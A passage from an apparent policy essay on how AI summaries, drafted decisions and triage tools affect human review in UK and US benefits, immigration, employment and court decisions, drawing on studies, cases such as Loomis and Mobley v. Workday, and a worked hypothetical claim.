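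The opinion is limited as evidence because a campaign group commissioned it and the barristers worked from public information, which they often described as incomplete. The group has since summarised their conclusion as "likely unlawful". *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making at significant risk*, from Jackson's chambers, Doughty Street, is closer to the opinion's wording in describing a significant risk of being unlawful.

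### The official response

The Home Office said in a freedom of information reply that it would not tell applicants about its use of AI, because the summary was an additional aid and officials still had to review the full transcript. Its position had not changed by August 2026, when Turley confirmed that asylum seekers "are not specifically told", as Illingworth reports. The department has released its data protection assessments only in redacted form, according to the Open Rights Group, and has no plans for an independent audit.

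The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration may carry out an inspection. It has asked the group for more information while choosing next year's topics, but would not confirm to WIRED which topics it was considering. The inspector had already found in 2025 that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied".

The Open Rights Group said in March that the opinion "opens the way to legal challenges" by asylum applicants, according to EIN. As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on the tools. Since every asylum caseworker now has the tool, an applicant's lawyer can reasonably assume that the official had a summary, but would need a copy of the summary to show that it left something out.

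## Drafts: how suggested text becomes the decision

Most of what Mr Firth knew about Ms Rudd came from the summary, which the assistant then turned into a finished refusal. A draft supplies an outcome, the reasons for it and the wording, and Mr Firth could accept all three with a signature. To grant the claim, he would have had to reject the outcome, find evidence in the file for a different one and write new findings.

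He could also edit the draft, as he did when he corrected a date. But most small edits don't change the outcome, so frequent edits are only weak evidence that an agency's officials reach their own conclusions.

It matters whether the official decides before or after seeing the draft. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes uses AI to draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, after he has decided the case. The draft may contain mistakes, but he can compare it with a view he already holds. Mr Firth could not make that comparison because he had not decided anything when he opened his draft.

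Martin (2026), in the Thomson Reuters column *The AI Law Professor*, argues that a first draft acts as an anchor, pulling later judgements towards it. He thinks lawyers used to do their most important thinking in front of a blank page. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a similar process, based on 19 interviews and the logs of 1,291 writing sessions with an assistant that suggested opinionated text. The writers mostly evaluated and extended the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memories for ideas. An official who works this way might never think of a reason to grant a claim if the draft refuses it.

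### Nevada's unemployment appeals

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a decision. The pandemic left the state with a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals, and in 2023 its employment department began working with Google on a tool to draft the referees' decisions, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025).

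The tool receives the hearing transcript and case documents. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* explains that it also searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and that an existing Google model uses the results. The tool then produces a recommended decision that cites the relevant law. The referee checks the draft and must sign it before it takes effect.

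Several of the promised safeguards concern data. Google may not see information that identifies claimants or use the data for other purposes, and the state controls the encryption keys. The main protection against a wrong ruling is the referee. The contract also requires the tool to reach decisions that state workers judge correct in at least nine cases out of ten, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. If the tool only just met that target, a referee who signed every draft would get one appeal in ten wrong.

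The tool can be used without claimants' consent. According to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, claimants also cannot opt out and may not know the tool is being used.

In the department's tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said his staff had fixed both problems. The second problem resembles what happened with page 812. But a Nevada referee, unlike Mr Firth, was at the hearing and would probably notice if the draft left out an important witness.

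Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, told Route Fifty that the tool takes two minutes to produce a decision and the referee another three to five to check it. Some hearings last five hours. A spokesperson later told The Nevada Independent that the human review could add 10 to 30 minutes, while the whole process without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours. On those figures, the tool could slow down the simplest appeals. Most of the time saved would come from complicated appeals, where a short check is least likely to be enough.

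Accounts conflict on whether the tool is in use. In May 2025 Stanfield said it was already working and the backlog was "pretty much caught up". In an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation claimed that the tool had cut turnaround times by up to 75%. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that poor accuracy had delayed the rollout and that the department planned to start using the tool "in the coming weeks". The 75% figure therefore probably came from tests or limited use. As of early December 2026, the department does not seem to have published any results from live appeals.

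### What doctors did with faulty drafts

The closest experiment on how well professionals catch mistakes in drafts comes from medicine, where many doctors now receive AI-written replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors to review 18 such drafts, four of which contained errors. One draft, for example, missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and another mistook a child's dangerous complication of diabetes for a stomach bug.

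At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. On average they missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all of them. Even so, 90% said they trusted the tool.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. At least 65% missed each error, so a fair number must have edited a draft without correcting the error.

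The experiment was small and had no comparison group of doctors who wrote replies from scratch. A doctor who overlooked the blood clot in the draft might also have overlooked it in the patient's message. The experiment is good evidence that doctors miss many errors when they review drafts, but it does not establish that the drafts caused them to miss those errors.

Biro and colleagues suggest that people become less vigilant when most drafts are fine. In their simulation, 22% of the drafts were faulty. Nevada's contract allows up to 10%, so its referees would see fewer bad drafts but might also be less alert to them.

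Clinicians accept suggested drafts much less readily in real work. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, and in three of the live pilots clinicians used only 12% to 20% of the drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians in a Dutch hospital started from the draft for 58% of 919 messages, but fewer than half of those replies kept more than 10% of the suggested text.

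This may be partly because these messages are short. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 patient conversations, that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. A doctor can therefore delete a bad draft with almost no extra work. But Mr Firth would have to replace a full page of findings, and a Nevada referee may need a day to write up a hearing with several witnesses.

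Review also works better when the reviewer knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in medical notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions are particularly hard to spot.

### When the draft changes the writer's opinion

Drafts can also change what people think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue for one side. These participants expressed more of the assistant's opinion in their posts, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards it.

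A study published in March 2026 extended this to subjects such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. Mor Naaman, who worked on the 2023 experiment, said that few people realise a chatbot is pushing them towards a view, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Applying this to officials requires some caution. The researchers deliberately gave the 2023 assistant a position, and an opinion about social media, unlike an official's decision, isn't based on a case file or a legal test. Still, a draft refusal sets out the case against a person's claim, even if nobody intended the tool to favour refusals.

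Ordinary assistants can also change the position a text expresses. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Readers who did not know which version they were reading judged the writers more extreme (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8) in the AI-assisted text.

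In the same study, readers' ratings shifted by an average of 10.5 points across 20 characteristics when the model received only a number showing how far the writer agreed with a statement, and by 4.8 points when it was told to rewrite the writer's finished paragraph. Deciding first therefore seems to help a good deal, but even an official like Judge Rodriguez needs to check that the polished text still expresses his view. In a benefits decision, the model could easily turn "the evidence slightly favours refusal" into a letter that expresses no doubt, and an appeal tribunal would not know how close the case had been.

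The direction of the change is less certain. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which heavy use of AI raised the share of essays that stayed neutral by 68.9%. An official could end up with a letter firmer or vaguer than their own opinion.

In a second experiment, Röttger and colleagues told some writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, and had them acknowledge the warning before they edited. The warned writers edited no more often than the others. An agency that relies on a similar notice above each draft should not expect it to have much effect.

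### Two withdrawn court orders

In July 2025, US federal judges Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi each withdrew an order after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including invented quotations. Both judges later acknowledged that staff had used AI to help draft the orders, as PYMNTS notes.

The judges explained what had happened in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, which he published that October. A law student interning for Neals had used ChatGPT, against the judge's rules. A law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write the draft. Both judges said their orders had gone out before the usual review. Neals has since put his policy in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to check every draft, with printed copies of the cases it cites.

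These changes are sensible, but they depend on the assumption that the usual review would have caught the errors. A review would plausibly catch an invented quotation, but it is less likely to catch a fact the draft leaves out. A draft that already looks like a finished order may also make it easier to skip a step.

AI tools are already common in American courts. In a survey of 112 federal judges that Rodriguez co-authored, more than 60% had used one at least once in their judicial work, and about 22% used one daily or weekly.

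### The case for drafting tools

The best evidence that these tools save time comes from *Courts of Tomorrow*, in which Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant based on Pakistani statutes and case law, and training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course.

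Courts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. The researchers estimate a gain of 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, for a district with a typical share of these judges. Appeal rates fell slightly, so the extra speed does not seem to have made decisions obviously worse. But appeal rates are a rough measure, because people may not appeal a bad decision if they lack money or can't see what went wrong.

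The judges who had specific training sent the tool an average of 212 prompts, against 25 in the second group, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). The training also led them to ask for more help with improving and summarising text, and less often for complete documents or answers to open legal questions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using AI to polish a judge's own work than for a system like Nevada's, where the machine proposes the ruling. The European Commission would treat a tool that drafts judgments as high-risk.

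Results on speed were less encouraging in live pilots with doctors. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians did not spend less time on replies but reported lower workload and exhaustion. That is a benefit, since officials too probably make worse decisions when they are tired.

Supporters also expect drafts to make decisions more consistent. Nevada's department says its tool has significantly improved consistency, but its award entry gives no figures. Experiments with hypothetical court cases offer some indirect support. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments, and the model followed the law more accurately than the judges had. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) ran a similar test on several models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every decision, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout did so in only half. No model's decisions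 were affected by which party was more sympathetic.

Claimants have good reason to want that consistency, because a benefit should not depend on which official handles the claim. But in these experiments the model received all the materials it needed. Ms Rudd's assistant could have applied the rule on seated work perfectly and still drafted a refusal, because it was working from its own incomplete summary.

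Drafts can also give people fuller reasons. An overworked caseworker may write two sentences where an assistant writes a page, and a claimant can challenge a page of reasons more easily. In the Pakistani experiment, the researchers used another language model to compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training. It chose the later one 59% of the time. Two experienced lawyers checked 90 of these pairs and agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other, so its choices did not just reflect a bias towards machine-written text.

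Longer reasons are useful to Ms Rudd only if they are the reasons for the decision. If Mr Firth refused her claim because the draft looked right, the page of findings contains the assistant's justification for a refusal, but an appeal tribunal would read it as his own assessment of the evidence.

### California's rule on police reports

California's SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, sets requirements for the draft itself. It covers police reports that officers write wholly or partly with AI. Some departments use software that turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a narrative, which the officer then edits and signs. Prosecutors may rely on these reports when deciding whether to charge someone, though the reports are not themselves decisions.

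The report must disclose that the officer used AI and identify the program. The officer must sign a statement that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the tool and which recordings the tool used.

Under California's law, nobody has to show that the draft influenced the officer, while Colorado's Act excludes tools that people use solely to draft. California's approach is easier to apply, and storing a text file costs very little. But an officer can sign the statement without reading carefully, and a first draft that matches the final report could mean either that the officer checked it and agreed or that they never read it.

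If a similar rule applied to benefit decisions, Ms Rudd's letter would tell her that an assistant had helped write it. A lawyer who obtained the first draft could see that Mr Firth had changed only a date. The record of what the tool used would probably help Ms Rudd more, because it would list the summary instead of her medical records, and she could then ask to see the summary.

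## Triage: which cases get attention

The summary and the draft came late in Ms Rudd's claim. Eleven weeks before Mr Firth opened the claim, the assistant had labelled her letter "change of address", which put the claim in the ordinary queue. The label did not change her entitlement, but it meant she waited as long as someone reporting a new address.

Sorting can also affect how closely anyone examines a case. DWP uses a machine-learning model to assess requests for advances, which are repayable early payments of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Requests that the model rates as the highest fraud risk go to an employee, who reviews all the relevant information, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* Honest applicants in that group have to wait for the review, and fraudulent requests that the model rates as lower risk may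 not be examined closely.

Some files are never opened, such as those of the low-scoring candidates in the ICO's work on recruitment. Some child-welfare agencies also use screening scores to help choose which reports to investigate.

### Where the decision happens in a sequence

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, found five complications in applying Article 22 of the GDPR to what they call multi-stage profiling, in which several manual and automated steps together affect a person.

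A process can have adequate human involvement in general and still be fully automated for some people, as in the ICO's example of a hiring manager who only glanced at the candidates marked red.

It is also unclear which step counts as the decision. In Ms Rudd's claim it could be the label, the refusal or the whole sequence, and each answer has a problem. If the label is a decision, the agency makes thousands of automated decisions a day, most of which harm nobody. If only the refusal counts, the law covers Mr Firth's review but not the delay, which he did not cause. If the whole sequence counts as one decision, one person's involvement at any step could be enough to take it outside the article.

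Another question is whether a significant effect has to occur or only be possible. The label is harmless to most people who have moved. If only actual effects count, the agency can't know in advance whose label needs safeguards.

An early automated step can also rule out some outcomes before a person gets involved. A recruiter who chooses freely among 20 shortlisted candidates cannot choose any of the 480 the software left out. Binns and Veale also worry that focusing on the final step can distract courts and regulators from the earlier ones.

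They do not fix the decision at one point in the sequence, and they doubt that courts and regulators will find an interpretation that is clear, fair and consistent for many realistic systems. Two years later, the court in SCHUFA gave part of an answer by holding that an early step can be the decision if the people who act later draw strongly on it. That test is hard to apply to a queue. Mr Firth relied on the label only by opening claims in the order he received them, and that order affected when Ms Rudd got an answer but not its content.

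### Ten thousand claims in two queues

Suppose Ms Rudd's agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 300 are urgent. The assistant puts 1,000 claims in a fast queue, including 200 of the urgent ones. Officials look at all 1,000 and move 800 to the slow queue. Nobody checks whether the other 9,000 belong there.

| | Fast queue | Slow queue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Not urgent | 800 | 8,900 | 9,700 |
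| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that officials reject, is 80%. Officials corrected every mistake they saw, but they saw none of the 100 urgent claims in the slow queue. An agency could present the override rate as proof that its officials think for themselves, and it would be partly right, but the rate doesn't show whether urgent claims reach them.

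The override rate depends only on the fast queue. It would still be 80% if the slow queue contained no urgent claims, or 2,000 of them. Statisticians therefore use two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are urgent, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of urgent claims that the tool flagged, here 200 out of 300, or about 67%. Officials who review the flagged claims can work out the precision but not the recall, because they don't know there are 300 urgent claims in total.

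An agency that looks only at overrides could easily make things worse. Officials who send back four claims out of five will probably complain, and the agency might respond by making the assistant more selective. Suppose it then flags 400 claims, 150 of them urgent. The override rate falls to 62.5%, which looks like an improvement, but the number of urgent claims in the slow queue has risen from 100 to 150. Retraining the tool only on officials' corrections to flagged claims could have the same effect, because those corrections would reduce wrong flags without including any of the urgent claims it had missed.

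### Checking the claims nobody flagged

The agency can estimate the number of missed claims by having officials read a random sample from the slow queue. About one claim in 90 there is urgent, so a sample of 900 would contain about ten. If officials found ten, the agency could infer that the whole queue held roughly 50 to 180 urgent claims. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the assistant misses a substantial share of urgent claims.

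Small samples can be falsely reassuring. If officials read 100 claims from the slow queue, they would find no urgent ones about a third of the time. Reading 900 would take nearly as much work as reviewing the fast queue, but the agency could spread the checks over several months if the tool and the kinds of claims stayed much the same.

Mixing the sampled claims into the fast queue unmarked would help officials judge each claim without knowing how the assistant had sorted it. They could also compare the missed claims and might find, for instance, that many came from people who mention their most serious problem in the last line.

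Sampling mostly helps future claimants. A sample of 900 would find about ten of the 100 people whose urgent claims the assistant missed, and the rest would keep waiting unless the agency changed the tool and sorted the queue again.

Another method is cheaper but slower. If officials eventually read every claim, they can record whether each one should have been in the fast queue. Mr Firth could have done this for Ms Rudd's claim if he had read her letter to the end, though by then she had already waited eleven weeks.

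### Messages and letters at the Department for Work and Pensions

One of DWP's sorting tools processes about two million messages a month from Universal Credit claimants and flags those that may indicate a risk of harm. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a public record from October 2025, gives the tool's precision as 15.3% and its recall as 79.7% for 2024. For every 100 urgent messages, the tool flags about 80 and misses about 20, and it also flags roughly 440 that aren't urgent.

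The tool searches for words and phrases, gives each a weight and flags a message if the total is high enough. It is not a language model. DWP considered large language models but does not currently use them for this.

The true recall may be lower than 79.7%. The developers trained and tested the tool on messages that specialist staff had flagged under an earlier process, and those staff only flagged messages containing particular key words. DWP acknowledges that the data may therefore label some urgent messages without those words as non-urgent. If the 2024 figure relies on similar flags, the tool could miss a message such as "I can't do this any more" without lowering its measured recall.

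DWP has a better safeguard than the agency in the invented example, because case managers still review every message and can add a flag themselves. DWP also lists non-standard spelling as a risk, and says that using the tool for "prioritisation rather than decision making" partly mitigates it. That protects people from losing a benefit over a spelling mistake, but it doesn't prevent a late reply to someone at risk of harm, because that delay would result from the prioritisation itself.

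DWP's system for letters does use a language model, BART, which is one of the two 2019 models that Rickman used as benchmarks for care summaries. BART first checks a letter for signs of vulnerability, and only if it finds none does the letter receive a label such as "change of address". A letter like Ms Rudd's would get that label only if the first check missed her eviction.

DWP has published no precision or recall figures for this system. The developers tested it on at least 15 synthetic documents for each theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters, and report that it handled the test set "without failure". This is weak evidence, because a tool that misread one letter in ten would still get 15 out of 15 right about a fifth of the time, even if the synthetic letters closely resembled real ones. After launch, staff reviewed the outputs daily and adjusted the thresholds.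 DWP says this improved precision but doesn't say whether it improved recall.

DWP still handles letters in the usual way alongside the system, so staff should eventually deal with a letter that the scanner misses. But claimants don't know that software sorts their post. The Independent reports that an internal assessment concluded they "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". A claimant who did know might phone about an eviction as well as writing.

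### The Home Office's tool for immigration cases

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool, or IPIC, recommends which case an enforcement caseworker should consider next and for what action. It applies fixed rules and is not a language model. The Home Office has used it since 2019 or 2020, and in 2024 it covered about 41,000 asylum seekers facing removal action, according to Eastern Eye's *AI tool used by Home Office for immigration decisions raises concerns* (2024).

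The Home Office says that IPIC recommends which case a caseworker should prioritise, not whether to grant an application or bail. Staff can accept or reject each recommendation, have no targets for either, and are encouraged to reject unsuitable ones. To start the action, staff who accept a recommendation must still enter it in another system. The ICO accepted this account in its *Decision notice* (2024), along with the department's statement that the tool does no profiling. But the ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold details of the tool from a freedom of information request, and it did not rule on whether the tool complied with data protection law.

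Privacy International, a campaign group, filed a complaint on that question in August 2025. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* explains that caseworkers have to give a reason when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The group calls these features "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny.

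Both accounts could be accurate. A department can sincerely encourage staff to reject bad recommendations and still give them a form that makes rejecting them slower. The form has an innocent explanation, since developers need to know why a recommendation was wrong before they can fix the rule behind it. But the Home Office could get the same information with less pressure on staff by also asking for a reason when they accept a recommendation, either every time or in a random share of cases.

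The unequal effort matters more for IPIC than it would for Ms Rudd's queue. Claimants in her queue suffer when the assistant misses an urgent claim, but IPIC may harm a migrant by flagging a case, because the action it recommends could lead to detention or removal. Caseworkers see the cases flagged wrongly and can correct them if they examine the recommendations properly. The Home Office's annual check of a random sample of data from its rules is useful, but it does not show how carefully a caseworker considered an individual recommendation.

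The complaint covers a second tool, used in quarterly reviews of migrants who wear GPS ankle tags. According to Privacy International, the tool calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag. It also recommends whether to keep the tag or replace it with a device that isn't fitted to the body, and the reviewer can only accept or reject the recommendation. If this is correct, an early automated step limits what the reviewer can decide later.

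Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* asks the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using both tools to process personal data, or at least to make that processing lawful. The complaint also says that some of the processing may amount to solely automated decisions. As of early December 2026, the ICO does not seem to have announced an outcome.

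### Mobley v. Workday

An American case tests whether the supplier of a sorting tool can be liable for the tool's effects. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. He and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools discriminate against job applicants who are Black, female, disabled or over 40.

Workday's main defence is that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. But US discrimination law does not require a decision to be solely automated, and it can apply to an employer's agents as well as the employer.

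In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers. She found it plausible that its tools participate in hiring decisions, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She ruled this way partly to avoid loopholes in liability, as the law firm Seyfarth notes in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*. The CJEU had a similar concern in the SCHUFA case.

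In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim. She found that sorting and ranking applicants amounted to a unified policy and that the rankings could be a hiring recommendation, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). In June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to have claims dismissed. The surviving claims include one that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history.

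These rulings came early in the case, when the judge was considering whether the allegations could succeed. None of them establishes that Workday discriminated against anyone or that employers relied on its rankings, and the evidence may not support those allegations.

Workday is contesting whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 it opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent several nationwide classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The dispute concerns three features, which compare a CV with a job posting, measure how well an application matches a vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that two different companies built them using different data, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use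 them. Lin does not seem to have ruled on either request by early December.

This is a serious argument against one large lawsuit, because a recruiter who reads every application uses a ranking very differently from one who stops after the first page. It is less persuasive as a reason why Workday could never be responsible, because if recruiters regularly stop at the fiftieth name, the software has in practice rejected everyone below it.

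Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the collective. To belong, they have to show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, which they can hardly know without records from Workday or the employers. Ms Rudd would have the same difficulty with her label.

### The case for triage

The best argument for triage is that someone has to wait when staff can't read everything at once. Handling claims in order of arrival also sorts them, but it ignores urgency. Before DWP introduced its tool for Universal Credit messages, staff flagged urgent ones by hand, which took over 24 hours. DWP's most senior official had told Parliament that the department wanted to use technology to identify serious risks of harm, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025).

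In the invented queue, the assistant cuts the average wait for an urgent claim from ten working days to under five. This assumes that officials can read 500 claims a day and would otherwise read all 10,000 in order of arrival, with the urgent ones spread evenly among them. With the assistant, officials read the fast queue in the first two days, so its 200 urgent claims wait about one day on average. They then read the slow queue, including the 800 claims they moved back, and the 100 missed urgent claims wait about twelve days.

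A tool can therefore do a lot of good even if it misses a third of urgent claims and four in five of the claims it flags are not urgent. Officials spend some time reading the wrongly flagged claims, but this is often worth accepting to find more people in danger. Claimants whom the tool misses wait two days longer than they would have without it, which is a modest harm compared with the benefit to the others.

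However, this calculation assumes officials keep working through the slow queue. New claims arrive every day, and if the flagged ones always go first, the others could wait almost indefinitely. The agency could prevent this by setting a maximum wait for every claim and employing enough staff to meet it. With a four-week limit, Mr Firth would have opened Ms Rudd's claim seven weeks earlier, even with the wrong label on her letter.

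## Risk scores in criminal courts: the earlier dispute over advisory tools

American judges were receiving risk scores years before they were offered language models. The scores are advisory and the judge still decides, so the arguments about them resemble those about language model assistants. The scores are also recorded, and researchers have compared them with the judges' later decisions.

### What a score takes in and what the judge receives

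Most of these tools are weighted checklists that add up points for facts correlated with reoffending, such as youth and previous arrests. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, the tools in use rarely involve machine learning.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges use when deciding whether to release someone before trial, uses nine factors to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the recommendation for each combination of scores. Two people with the same scores could get different recommendations in different counties, because the recommendation depends on how much risk each county accepts as well as on the prediction from data.

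Researchers often measure such tools by their AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. If you picked one person who went on to offend and one who did not, a tool in that range would give the first a higher score roughly two times in three. Scores with that accuracy are useful to a judge but leave plenty of room to disagree with them.

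The judge may not see the tool's own recommendation. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) found that the pretrial officers who run the tools can override a recommendation before the hearing, away from public scrutiny. The study drew on 74 interviews in eight jurisdictions.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known ruling on these scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool.

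COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview. It displays three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, for the risk of offending before trial, of reoffending generally and of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, which showed 12 previous arrests, but the tool's developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret.

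The report also stated that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

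Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process in three ways.

| Loomis's claim | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He could not check the score's accuracy because the method was secret | He could check the answers about his record and dispute the resulting score |
| The score described a group, so his sentence was not individual | The score was one factor among several, and the judge was free to disagree with it |
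| COMPAS took his gender into account | This made the predictions more accurate, and he had not proved that the judge relied on gender |

The first answer is the weakest, because Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests but not how much they should have raised his score. Similar secrecy later helped persuade the CJEU, in the SCHUFA case, to treat a credit score as a decision in its own right.

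The Wisconsin court allowed judges to use COMPAS when considering whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as it is not "the determinative factor". Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and they may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. In practice the permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, because a judge who finds that someone can't be supervised safely will usually send that person to prison.

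The court concluded that the score had not determined Loomis's sentence, mainly because the judge had cited other factors and later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may have been right, given Loomis's record. But he said so after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people who have seen a score can't easily tell what they would have thought without it. A note of his view written before he saw the score would have been more convincing. One of Colorado's proposed standards treated such a note as the best evidence.

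Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, by which she meant depend on it. The distinction makes sense, but a judge who lists the score among the reasons for a sentence could be doing either.

### Whether a warning helps

The court also required every background report with a COMPAS score to include written warnings. They tell the judge that:

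- the developer keeps the method secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
- nobody has yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin
- some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- its developer designed it for the corrections department and not for sentencing.

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argued that these warnings would probably not work because they don't tell judges how much to discount a score. For example, the fourth warning mentions "questions" about race but gives no figures. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, a finding Northpointe disputed. A judge who reads only the warning can't tell whether to treat a Black defendant's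 score of eight as a seven or a four. ProPublica's figure describes errors across a group, so it wouldn't tell the judge how to adjust one defendant's score, but it would show how serious the criticism was.

The Harvard comment also expressed doubt that judges understood the tools well enough to correct for their faults. Justice Shirley Abrahamson had admitted that her own court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". She thought the court was wrong to refuse to hear from Northpointe, and she wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, objected that the court had given defendants warning labels but no actual protection.

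The Harvard comment predicted how judges would react without measuring it. Its prediction fits the later experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which a warning did not make writers edit more. But the comment also assumed that judges find it hard to go against a score, and studies of real courts suggest that they do so fairly often.

### Kentucky: a change that faded

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges considerably changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial increased along with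 the releases.

Supporters hoped such tools would let courts release many more people without endangering the public, and critics feared wider racial gaps. Stevenson found neither effect in Kentucky after accounting for different trends across the state's regions. An evaluation that ended after a few months would have made the law look more effective than it was.

A recommendation can also affect a judge separately from the prediction behind it. In a 2024 paper, Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges could defend themselves by pointing to the recommendation if someone they released committed a serious crime. Because some judges followed these recommendations more than others, the gap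 in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores grew.

### Virginia: advice that judges adapted to their own aims

Virginia set out to divert 25% of its nonviolent offenders from prison or jail, and in July 2002 it introduced a statewide risk score to help choose them. The score is based on factors such as age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the scoring worksheets. If the total is below a cutoff, the judge sees a ticked box on the cover page marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The exact score appears a few pages later.

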